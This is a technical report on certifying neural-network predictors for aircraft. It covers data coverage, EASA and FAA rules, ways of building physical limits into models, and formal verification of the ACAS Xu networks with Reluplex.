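| Time to closest approach, up to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 | 1 |

Reducing two variables to a single range each cut 55,296,000 cells to 192,000. Two rules then removed more. The first concerns aircraft that are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. In these scenarios the other aircraft flies level and the aircraft with the system changes height by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A near miss means a vertical gap of 100 feet or less, so the largest relevant gap with τ seconds to go is

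h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ) feet

With ten seconds left, the relevant range is 633 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, it is the full 1,500 feet. The second rule removed encounters in which the vertical gap was already growing. Together, the rules left 76,416 cells.

The existing data had 1.97 million rows from earlier projects, but these fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36 per cent), or about 300 rows per occupied cell. Coverage dropped to 2.62 per cent after the two rules removed more than two thirds of the occupied cells. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed the old scenarios for coverage, but it shows that a large data set can still cover few cells.

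Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. The height rule supports this as long as the other aircraft stays level. The rule about growing gaps is less secure because it is based on where the aircraft are heading before the network issues an advisory. If one aircraft is 300 feet above another and climbing, the encounter is harmless until a faulty network issues an advisory to descend. Testing cells where the gap is growing could reveal such a fault.

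The largest cut is also the most doubtful, because the previous advisory influences the next one and testing with only one does not show what the system does with the other eight. The fixed vertical speed leaves out every encounter in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and these choices kept it small enough to follow.

An empty cell is clear evidence of a gap, but full coverage would not show that the network is right. One point fills a cell whether the network's answer there is good or bad, and a cell may contain both good and bad answers.

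### The rules as they stand

An applicant today must satisfy the ordinary airworthiness rules, such as Part 25 or CS-25, and any special conditions for the aircraft. AI-specific documents are less binding. A paper that EASA (2026) submitted to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities gives the dates of the agency's documents, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports the status of its rulemaking as of September.

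| Document | Stage | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | published March 2024 | guidance that EASA can apply to a particular project |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | published November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending in September | none until adopted |
| EASA's second proposal | still to come in September 2026 | none |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | published June 2026; comments closed in August | draft guidance |
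| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | first publication expected in 2026 | industry standard, one way to show compliance if an authority accepts it |
| FAA roadmap | published July 2024 | strategy |
| FAA issue paper for Collins Aerospace | approved | agreed method for one function |

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper has the most detailed objectives, although EASA states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Applicants should define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system. The test data should provide "coverage of the whole ODD", and applicants should measure performance on independent data and put a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. The system should also record enough data for continuing safety assessment and accident investigation.

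Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins, report two further restrictions. EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples. It will also not accept learned components at design assurance levels A and B, the two strictest levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so.

EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to define an operational domain for each system and show that the training, validation and test data represent it accurately. In service, they would have to track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. A certified model could not keep learning in operation.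 Its developers would retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

The proposal is general, and a second one will connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. Until then, Issue 02 is probably the best guide to what EASA will ask for, because the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* make it the basis of the rulemaking.

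According to EASA (2026), proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The example predictor needs none of these additions.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, are preparing a joint standard for developing and certifying products that use machine learning. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their classification as groundwork for it, so the standard's treatment of the domain will probably distinguish nominal, edge and corner cases in much the same way. Kaakai and colleagues also propose safeguards, including monitors for extreme values and a switch to a backup when the model receives data outside its domain. Werner and colleagues expected the standard to appear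 in 2026.

The FAA's roadmap sets out seven principles, such as starting with less critical uses and relying on existing safety methods where they suffice. None is a specific requirement on the domain, monitoring or evidence. The FAA settles those requirements case by case in issue papers, which record how an applicant will show that a novel feature complies.

Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because it only advises and is at level D, the lowest grade with any safety effect. The company's submission described the network and its domain, the data and how Collins collected it, the training procedure, and test results against the requirements.

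This is the closest precedent for the example predictor, which also only advises. But a poor cruising altitude mostly wastes fuel, whereas a crew that trusted the overspeed forecast might react late when it failed. The predictor might therefore need a stricter grade than D, even though the jet keeps its conventional overspeed warning.

The American and European approaches may converge. The FAA and EASA plan regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

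### The pilots' objection to black boxes

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control and in maintenance. It uses the term for systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. It wants AI certified to the same standards as any other aviation system, and open to scrutiny after a failure. It also warns that a model may stop producing answers at the edge of its domain, or produce a made-up answer without alerting the user.

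EASA agrees that transparency matters and asks for explanations suited to the user. Engineers need enough detail to investigate errors, and pilots need to know what the output means and when to distrust it. EASA does not require anyone to follow a network's internal calculations. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight is impossible. EASA also limits how critical the first systems may be.

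Taken strictly, the pilots' condition would exclude every large neural network, since nobody can trace what its individual parameters do. The Qantas accident of 2008 partly supports both sides. Hand-written software pitched the aircraft down, but investigators could find the faulty rule and Airbus could replace it. After a similar failure in a neural network, engineers could retrain and retest the model but might never learn exactly what had gone wrong.

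The warning about the edge of the domain applies to the example predictor because a network of this kind outputs a speed and a load factor for any input. Even when the input comes from outside the domain, such as from an iced wing, the numbers look no different from good ones, so separate software has to recognise that the aircraft has left the domain.

The two sides also disagree about how much authority AI should have. EASA's proposal covers systems that make some decisions automatically under human oversight, while the association opposes giving AI even limited operational authority where safety is critical. A display that only warns the crew avoids this dispute.

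### Evidence for the example predictor

An applicant could build its case from the questions that EASA suggests authorities ask and from the contents of Collins's submission. For the example predictor, that means:

1. **A statement of purpose.** The predictor warns of a forecast beyond a limit within ten seconds. It does not control the aircraft or replace the existing overspeed warning.
2. **A safety assessment.** This covers missed warnings, false alarms and misplaced trust, and justifies the assurance level.
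3. **The domain.** Each parameter needs a range, a distribution, a source and a link to the aircraft's operating conditions. Each exclusion needs a reason and a means of detection.
4. **A history of the data.** It records where the data came from, its units, and any corrections. All the points from one flight belong in the same set, because neighbouring seconds are nearly identical and splitting them would make the test too easy.
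5. **A coverage report.** It lists the cells, the physical argument for each one removed, the number of points in the rest and those still empty.
6. **Test results by region.** A good average over cruise flight could hide large errors above 350 knots. The results should include missed and false warnings, edge and corner cases, and a bound on the error for new data.
7. **Robustness tests.** Small input errors, such as 3 knots of airspeed or 2 per cent of weight, should not change the forecast by much more than the physics would.
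8. **Proof that the installed model matches the tested one.** Converting a network for an aircraft computer can alter its outputs, so the applicant has to compare the two versions and control later changes.
9. **Tests outside the domain.** With flaps extended, ice on the wing or disagreeing sensors, the display must show that no forecast is available.
10. **Crew material.** The manual and training explain what a warning means, what to do about it and when the predictor is off.
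11. **A monitoring plan.** Ten seconds after each forecast, the aircraft's own instruments show whether it was right. The plan sets the error that triggers an investigation. It must also allow for successful warnings: if the crew slows down in response, the predicted overspeed never happens, and a simple comparison would count the warning as a mistake.

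## Why training does not ensure the limits, and how to build them into a model

The example predictor learns by reducing the average difference between its forecasts and what recorded aircraft did ten seconds later, and that calculation includes no limits. The network learns some physics from the recorded flights, but it can still forecast states that no aircraft could reach. It is also likely to be least accurate above VMO, where the crew most needs a warning.

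### Where violations come from

An average hides rare errors. Suppose the forecasts are wrong by 2 knots in ordinary flight and by 20 knots above VMO, and that one test point in a thousand lies above VMO. The mean error is

0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 2.02 knots

Reducing the 20 knots to 2 would improve this score by less than 1 per cent, so the training signal for doing so is weak. The network also has little data near the limits to learn from.

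Even a predictor that is equally accurate at all speeds makes mistakes near a limit. Suppose the limit is 350 knots and the predictor's speed errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 knots. If the jet will be flying at 345 knots, the forecast exceeds the limit when the error is more than one standard deviation above zero, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If the jet will be flying at 355 knots, about 16 per cent of forecasts fall below 350 and miss the exceedance. Warning the crew at a forecast of 345 knots would cut those misses to about 2 per cent, but half of the forecasts for a jet at 345 knots would then be false alarms. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a more accurate predictor. With a standard deviation of 2.5 knots and the original 350-knot threshold, both rates are about 2 per cent.

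Training on squared error can remove warnings altogether. For example, nine crews in ten might level off at 345 knots while the tenth continues to 365, with the preceding 30 seconds looking the same for all of them. The forecast with the lowest squared error is then the mean, 347 knots, so the display does not warn any of the crews.

The network predicts speed and load factor as separate outputs, and the loss adds up their errors. Suppose the jet will be at 200 knots and 1.9 g. A forecast of 190 knots and 2.2 g has the same loss as one of 210 knots and 1.6 g, because each is off by 10 knots and 0.3 g. But the wing can produce only 1.79 g at 190 knots, so the first forecast is impossible.

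Language models make this kind of mistake too. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *FLY-EVAL++*, asked 66 of them to forecast recorded flights in two types of light aircraft, giving 45 quantities each time. One model predicted a bank of 28.7 degrees, a ground speed of 250 knots and a turn rate of 0.8 degrees per second. In a level turn with no wind, the rate follows from the other two:

g tan φ / V = 9.81 × 0.547 / 128.6 ≈ 0.042 radians per second ≈ 2.4 degrees per second

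Each value is believable for some aircraft, but together they contradict each other.

Errors also grow with the length of the forecast. A model that predicts one second ahead can forecast ten seconds ahead by using each output as its next input. Over ten steps, a bias of half a knot per step adds up to 5 knots. Independent random errors partly cancel, so errors of 1 knot per step add up to about 3.2 knots (√10). After several steps, the inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data, which can make the errors grow faster.

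Wu and colleagues gave each model a "safety" score based on the size of its errors, not on how many limits it broke. An airspeed error below half a knot gets full marks, and one of 5 knots or more gets none. The 21 models they scored in full averaged 97.1 per cent when forecasting one step from a short history, but only 71.2 per cent over three steps. Their accuracy score is much less sensitive to such errors. In single-step forecasts without a history, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-3-Pro scored 91.8 and 92.6 per cent for accuracy but 64.5 and 92.7 per cent for safety. The accuracy score divides each error by the quantity's whole range, so an error of a few knots barely lowers it.

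The choice of limits also matters. One of the study's checks accepts any airspeed up to 500 knots, although the flights were in a Cessna 172 and a Diamond DA40. Wu and colleagues tried a safety score based on broad ranges, but it barely separated the models in single-step forecasts and did not separate them over three steps.

Recordings can also contain impossible states, because sensors and tracking software make errors. The clearest measurements come from research on self-driving cars. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) used a public collection of 250,000 traffic scenes and found that 27 per cent of the recorded paths were infeasible, meaning that at least one step exceeded a limit on acceleration or on how sharply the vehicle can turn. Some cars appeared to accelerate at 202 metres per second squared, about 20 g. A leading network trained on these recordings produced infeasible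 paths 88 per cent of the time, probably because it had learned to reproduce the noise.

*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) had already reported the problem. At least 16.5 per cent of the paths from the unconstrained networks broke a lenient limit on turning, without counting violations of any other limit.

Accuracy measures common in aviation would miss such faults. Petit and colleagues score FlowATC by how far its predicted paths are from the recorded path and by the probability it gives to the aircraft's true position. When they score only the closest of twenty predicted paths, the other nineteen could be unflyable without changing the score.

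### Penalties in the training loss

The mildest remedy adds a charge to the loss whenever a forecast breaks a limit:

loss = (forecast error)² + λ × max(0, −h)²

Here h is the limit's margin function, and engineers choose the weight λ. The second term is zero while the margin is positive. A penalty works with almost any formula that has a gradient, and it adds no running time after training.

It reduces violations but does not rule them out. Suppose noisy recordings make 1.89 g the load factor with the lowest squared error at 190 knots, 0.10 g above the stall limit. With the penalty, the lowest loss is at the point where the two terms balance, and the remaining excess is

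0.10 / (1 + λ) g

A penalty weight of 1 leaves an excess of 0.05 g and a weight of 9 leaves 0.01 g, but no finite weight removes the excess entirely. A very large weight can also make the network less accurate, because training then concentrates on reducing the penalty. The penalty applies only to the training examples, so it does not guarantee that predictions for other inputs stay within the limits.

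In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) trained small networks on 50 points from the middle of a curve and tested them over a wider range, where the output had to stay out of certain regions. HardNet and DC3 both correct the network's output, using methods explained below.

| Method | Mean squared error | Largest violation | Running time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.14 |
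| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.15 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 6.02 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.88 |

Both the error and the violations were worse with the penalty than with no constraint. The penalty did better in a simulation of a vehicle steering around two obstacles, where it cut the largest accumulated violation from about 158 to 7. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026), another comparison outside aviation, found that a penalty reduced violations modestly and projection reduced them by orders of magnitude, while prediction errors stayed nearly the same.

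Penalties can also work against each other. The planner in *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) designs paths that spend time in each area in proportion to a target map. A penalty for entering a no-fly zone cut violations from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent, but the correlation with the map fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Adding a second penalty, for acceleration, made the path smoother but reduced the correlation to 0.66 and raised violations to 0.8 per cent, slightly more than with no penalties. Increasing the weight of the no-fly penalty should reduce violations again, but also lower the correlation further.

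Since some violations remain, engineers have to count them. *A Neural Envelope Method for Rapid Gradient-based Optimum Takeoff Trajectory Design* (2026) trains a take-off planner with penalties and picks the best version by the share of random designs that satisfy every constraint. This share is a better basis for choosing than the loss, because a small average penalty could come from many slight violations or a few large ones.

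### Bounded outputs and clamping

A bounded output function makes values outside a chosen range impossible. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, which turns any number z into one between −1 and 1:

y = lowest + (highest − lowest) × (1 + tanh z) / 2

If engineers bound airspeed and load factor separately this way, the allowed region is a rectangle that still contains 190 knots and 2.2 g. It works much better to bound the lift coefficient. The example jet's lift coefficient lies between −1.0 and 1.5 with the flaps retracted, so the network can output

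C_L = 0.25 + 1.25 tanh z

and the program can calculate the load factor at 60,000 kilograms from it:

n = (C_L / 1.5) × (V / 142)²

At 190 knots the result cannot exceed 1.79 g, whatever the network does.

The tanh curve flattens towards its ends, so its gradient at z = 2 is about one fourteenth of that at z = 0. The network therefore learns slowly from training examples close to the stall, which are already scarce. Its output also never quite reaches the maximum lift coefficient.

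Clamping is simpler. The program leaves values inside the range alone and moves any other value to the nearest end:

y = min(max(y, lowest), highest)

Engineers can add a clamp to a finished model in one line of code. During training, however, a clamp cuts off the gradient when the output is beyond the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.79 g, the correct answer is 1.5 g, and the network outputs 2.2 g. The clamp returns 1.79 g, and it would return the same value if the network's output were 2.15 g. The loss does not change, so the gradient is zero and training does not lower the output. Adding the clamp after training avoids this problem but leaves the network as inaccurate as before.

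### Projection onto the allowed set

Projection replaces a forbidden output with the nearest allowed one, and it can change several quantities at once. For a single linear limit, written aᵀy ≤ b, there is an exact formula:

P(y) = y − a × max(0, aᵀy − b) / ‖a‖²

Here y is the list of outputs, a is a list of coefficients and b is a number. The expression aᵀy − b is the amount by which the output breaks the limit. If this amount is negative, the maximum is zero and the output does not change. Otherwise the output moves perpendicular to the boundary and stops on it. In Min and Azizan's example, the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, and the formula moves (3, 5) to (4, 4).

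"Nearest" has no meaning until engineers choose how many knots count as much as one g. For the forecast of 190 knots and 2.2 g, suppose that 5 knots and 0.1 g are equally large errors. The stall boundary is a curve, but near 190 knots the program can use its tangent:

n ≤ 1.79 + 0.0188 × (V − 190)

The boundary curves upwards, so the tangent never lies above it, and any pair that satisfies the tangent also satisfies the real limit. In the scaled units x = (V − 190)/5 and y = n/0.1, the limit is −0.942x + y ≤ 17.90. The forecast is the point (0, 22), which breaks it by 4.10. Dividing by ‖a‖², which is 0.942² + 1 = 1.888, gives 2.17, and the projected point is

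(0 + 0.942 × 2.17, 22 − 2.17) = (2.04, 19.83)

or about 200 knots and 1.98 g. If 20 knots counted as much as 0.1 g, the same method would return 210 knots and 2.17 g.

The program could also change only one value, cutting the load factor to 1.79 g, as clamping does, or raising the speed to 211 knots. The table compares these repairs for two physically possible outcomes.

| Repair | Forecast | Error if the jet reaches 190 knots and 1.3 g | Error if it reaches 230 knots and 2.2 g |
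| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 190 knots, 2.2 g | 0 knots, 0.90 g | 40 knots, 0 g |
| Cut the load factor | 190 knots, 1.79 g | 0 knots, 0.49 g | 40 knots, 0.41 g |
| Raise the speed | 211 knots, 2.2 g | 21 knots, 0.90 g | 19 knots, 0 g |
| Nearest point | 200 knots, 1.98 g | 10 knots, 0.68 g | 30 knots, 0.22 g |

All three repairs satisfy the stall limit, but none is accurate in both cases. Cutting the load factor introduces an error of 0.41 g in the second case, where the original load factor was right. Raising the speed introduces a similar error in the first case. If the true state also satisfies the tangent constraint, projecting the forecast to the nearest point always brings it closer to the true state in the scaled units, though perhaps not close enough to be useful.

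Adding projection to a finished model is therefore a poor substitute for rejecting the forecast. Projection is more useful during training, when the loss compares the projected output with the recorded one and the network learns to account for the correction. Min and Azizan prove that their projection layer does not reduce what a network can represent, except by ruling out functions that break the limits. They do not prove that training will find a good function.

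Enforcing several limits at once is harder. HardNet's closed formula handles at most as many two-sided linear limits as the network has outputs. The example predictor has two outputs, so the formula can enforce ranges for speed and load factor but not the stall limit as well. *CAffNet* (2026) also uses a closed formula and accepts any number of linear limits. *HardNet++* (2026) handles curved limits, such as the stall boundary, by repeatedly replacing the boundary with a straight approximation and taking a partial step towards it, though the repeated steps take time.

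An older method, *DC3* (2021), predicts some of the variables, calculates the rest from the equations that link them, and then reduces any remaining violations by taking small steps down the gradient. A fixed number of steps may not remove them all, as Min and Azizan's table shows. On a larger task with 100 variables, both DC3 and HardNet satisfied all the constraints. HardNet came closer to the best known answer and trained in about 22 minutes, compared with an hour for DC3 and a little over a minute for an unconstrained network.

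Min and Azizan chose these tests to demonstrate their own method, and none involves aircraft. In the curve test, the constraints also narrowed the range of possible answers in regions without training data, which accounts for much of HardNet's lead in accuracy. An aircraft's limits would narrow a predictor's answers far less, because ordinary flight is well inside them. A wrong forecast of 300 knots and 1.2 g is within every limit, so no projection would change it.

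### Predicting accelerations and controls

The most thorough remedy is to have the network predict what drives the motion and leave the motion itself to a flight model. For wings-level flight, the network could output the thrust T and the lift coefficient, both bounded, and the program would then calculate

n = ½ ρ V² S C_L / W

dV/dt = (T − D) / m − g sin γ

dγ/dt = g (n − cos γ) / V

where D is drag, m is mass and γ is the angle of the flight path above the horizon. The program adds up these changes in small time steps, starting from the jet's measured state. Speed and load factor can no longer contradict each other, and the speed cannot jump. If thrust and drag stay within bounds that allow at most 5 knots per second either way, a jet now at 340 knots will be between 290 and 390 in ten seconds in every forecast.

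The flight model is only as accurate as its data on drag, weight and thrust, and the equations above leave out gusts. Errors in acceleration also accumulate, so a constant error of half a knot per second puts the predicted speed off by 5 knots after ten seconds, the same error that produced the 16 per cent of missed exceedances. Training is also slower, because the gradient must pass back through every time step.

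Researchers have used parts of this design for aircraft. In *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling*, Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 5,000 Airbus A320 flights. It predicts how quickly true airspeed and flight-path angle change, and ordinary equations supply the vertical speed, Mach number and ground speed. They then used recorded autopilot settings to simulate 500 flights, from take-off to landing, by aircraft that were not in the training data. The average altitude error was 62 metres, compared with 167 metres for a simulation based on BADA. In descent, where overspeeds are a particular concern, the network's average airspeed error was 2.8 metres per second, or about 5.5 knots.

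The comparison favours the network because it learned from the same airline's fleet, while BADA describes aircraft in new condition. Jarry and colleagues point out that their design does not guarantee that predictions stay within aerodynamic or performance limits, and that it may behave unrealistically with unusual inputs. They did not bound the predicted rates of change or the results, and they measured accuracy but not violations of the limits.

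Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026), in *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, forecast the climbs of ten aircraft types from 60 days of British radar data. Their model draws random samples of thrust and airspeed suited to the weather, airline and route, and BADA's energy equation turns each sample into a climb:

dh/dt = (T − D) V f / (mg)

In this equation, h is altitude, not a margin, V is true airspeed, and f is the share of spare power that goes into climbing rather than accelerating. Accounting for the weather, airline and route improved the scores by about 20 per cent on average.

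The equation makes the climb rate match the thrust, but it cannot ensure that the thrust is sufficient. Aircraft in British airspace must climb at at least 500 feet per minute. At a steady 200 metres per second, the example jet needs about 7,500 newtons more thrust than drag to do this. Hodgkin and colleagues therefore discard every sampled climb that drops below the minimum rate. They rejected 2.8 and 3.2 per cent of the samples from their two new models, and 6.8 per cent from the earlier one that ignored the context. Their earlier study of descents, *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach* (2025), explains that they do not build the limit into the sampling because the relation between the random numbers and the finished trajectory is too complicated for a simple bound.

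Steering samples towards satisfying a limit is possible but less reliable than rejecting those that violate it. In *Diffusion Policies for Generative Modeling of Spacecraft Trajectories* (2025), adding a limit on the approach path during generation cut violations from almost 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

None of these aircraft studies compares violation rates with and without a motion layer that has bounded inputs. The best evidence for that comparison again comes from driving, where researchers have used such layers since at least 2019. The network in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) predicts acceleration and steering angle, clips them to allowed ranges and calculates the vehicle's path from them.

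Baden and colleagues bounded acceleration with a tanh function, limited how sharply vehicles could turn, and calculated the paths from the results. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the edges of the road, so every predicted path lies between them, in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*. Both teams started from the same type of network and used the same traffic recordings. The networks output six possible paths, and the table gives the average error of the closest one and the final error of the one the network rated most likely.

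| Study | Design | Infeasible paths | Closest of six (m) | Final error (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baden and colleagues | unconstrained | 99.6% | 0.82 | 6.57 |
| Baden and colleagues | motion layer and changes to how road users interact | 0% | 0.90 | 6.67 |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | unconstrained | 89.1% | 0.88 | 5.60 |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | motion layer | not reported | 1.10 | 6.12 |
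| Abouelazm and colleagues | motion layer and road edges | 0% | 0.95 | 5.51 |

(The 99.6 per cent is for a version that Baden and colleagues retrained with the same loss as their own model. The published version produced the 88 per cent above and was more accurate than both, partly because its developers had trained it for longer.)

The violation counts are zero by design, because the layers enforce the limits that the tests check. The experiments were needed to measure the loss of accuracy, which was small. Part of that loss arises because some recorded paths break the limits, and a model that obeys the limits cannot reproduce them. This alone accounts for an average error of about 0.2 metres.

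A path that obeys the motion limits can still be inaccurate. Abouelazm and colleagues tested left U-turns, which did not occur in the training data. The unconstrained network's closest path was off by 7.4 metres on average, and with the motion layer alone the error rose to 10.3 metres. Adding the road edges reduced it to 3.1 metres. When the researchers altered the shape of the roads on the map, the road edges reduced the share of predicted paths that left the road from 66 to 1 per cent. The road edges improved accuracy by adding information about where the car could go, which the motion limits did not contain.

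### When a hard constraint hides a hazard

Suppose engineers cap the example predictor's speed output at VMO, 350 knots. When the jet is going to reach 355 knots, the uncapped predictor warns the crew about 84 per cent of the time, while the capped one never does. The cap would probably still reduce the average error, because real exceedances are rare and it removes some overestimates when the true speed is just below the limit. A team that judged the predictor by accuracy alone could therefore adopt a change that makes it useless for overspeed warnings.

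A penalty for forecasting speeds above VMO weakens the warning more gradually. If the jet will reach 365 knots, the forecast with the lowest loss is

350 + 15 / (1 + λ) knots

which is 357.5 for a weight of 1 and 351.5 for a weight of 9. An ordinary underestimate of 2 knots would then cancel the warning. Capping forecast load factors at 2.5 g would suppress structural warnings in the same way.

Abouelazm and colleagues' model has a similar drawback. It keeps every predicted path within the road edges, so it cannot forecast that a car will leave the road. Hodgkin and colleagues' climb model cannot forecast an aircraft that fails to reach 500 feet per minute, because they discard such samples and also removed radar points below that rate from the training data. This suits the model's purpose of simulating ordinary traffic, but if controllers used it as a warning tool, it would miss the slow-climbing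 aircraft they need to find.

Even a physical limit can make a forecast worse if its inputs are wrong. If burning fuel has reduced the jet's mass to 45,000 kilograms but the layer still uses 60,000, it will reduce a correct forecast of 2.2 g at 190 knots to 1.79 g.

A repair layer can hide a poor network. In a test problem with two constraints, *Only Project Once* (2026) compares ways of training a network whose output then goes through a projector. If the projector repairs everything during training, the loss does little to correct the network's raw outputs, which continue to break the limits by large amounts. The paper's proposed loss instead penalises whatever violation remains after the first projection step, so the network learns to avoid errors that the projector cannot fix quickly. According to *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), researchers also know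 less about whether training converges on the right answer when the layer changes the output substantially.

Engineers should therefore record both the raw and the repaired forecast, and count violations in each. A correction of 0.01 g at the stall boundary is probably rounding or noise, but one of 0.41 g means the speed, the load factor, the assumed weight or a sensor is badly wrong. That error is no longer visible in the repaired forecast.

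## Checking a model before it flies

Running the example predictor on recorded flights shows how it behaves on those recordings. Formal verification checks whether any input in a whole region can produce an output beyond a given limit. The region might be every state in which the jet weighs 60,000 kilograms, has its flaps retracted and is flying at 180 to 200 knots. It contains infinitely many inputs, and almost none of them appear in any recording. A verification tool proves that no input breaks the limit, finds one that does (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

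One useful check is whether the example predictor can forecast a higher load factor than the wing can produce at the forecast speed. Another is whether it can miss a warning, for example by forecasting a speed below 350 knots ten seconds ahead when the jet is at 345 knots and has been gaining 2 knots per second.

### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network calculates a load factor n from a single input x, a measurement scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

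n = 1 + ReLU(2x − 1) + 1.2 ReLU(1 − x)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block of neural networks, returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. We want to know whether n can exceed 2.5 g.

The quickest method follows the range of each quantity through the network. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU returns a number between 0 and 1. The second does too. The total is therefore at most

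1 + 1 + 1.2 × 1 = 3.2 g

The bound is above 2.5 g, so it leaves open whether the network can exceed 2.5 g. The network never reaches the bound, because the first ReLU returns 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0.

Splitting the problem at x = 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on, gives the exact answer:

- **x from 0 to 0.5.** The first ReLU returns zero, so n = 2.2 − 1.2x, which falls from 2.2 to 1.6.
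- **x from 0.5 to 1.** The first ReLU returns 2x − 1, so n = 1.2 + 0.8x, which rises from 1.6 to 2.0.

Each case is a straight line, so its highest value is at one end. The maximum is 2.2 g, which proves that n stays below 2.5. If the limit were 2.0 g, as it is with the flaps extended, the same calculation would give x = 0 as a counterexample.

A third method replaces the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. With z = 2x − 1, that line is simply x, so

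n ≤ 1 + x + 1.2 (1 − x) = 2.2 − 0.2x ≤ 2.2

This proves the same maximum without a split, because the formula retains x and the two terms partly cancel. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer, and the tool usually has to split as well.

### Why the cases multiply

The second ReLU in the example needed no split, because 1 − x is never negative in the region, but each ReLU that can switch doubles the number of cases. Ten such ReLUs give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one.

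In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Their tool, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. It treats the network as a set of linear equations, lets some ReLUs temporarily hold wrong values, and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after several repairs have failed to settle it. Each split also narrows the possible range of the other ReLUs, and the tool could often work out the state of all the rest after splitting on about a tenth of them.

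### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose 2-gigabyte table Julian and colleagues had compressed into a network. The developers had since replaced that network with 45 small ones to make the calculation faster, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six layers with 300 ReLUs in total turn these inputs into five scores, one for each possible advisory, and this version of the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

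Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points. They wrote ten properties and looked for inputs that would violate them. In the table, "Clear" means "clear of conflict", the advisory that lets the aircraft carry on.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
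| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same intruder: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 3 |
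| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
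| 10 | Intruder far away, a different network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 6 |

The checks that produced an answer took about 244 hours, or ten days. Reluplex solved all eight simpler questions within a limit of four hours each, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

When a tool finds that a network violates a property, people still have to decide whether the violation matters. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault. The network did not match the original table, as the developers had already seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain it. Almost every network violated property 2, but the developers judged the networks acceptable and the property too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away.

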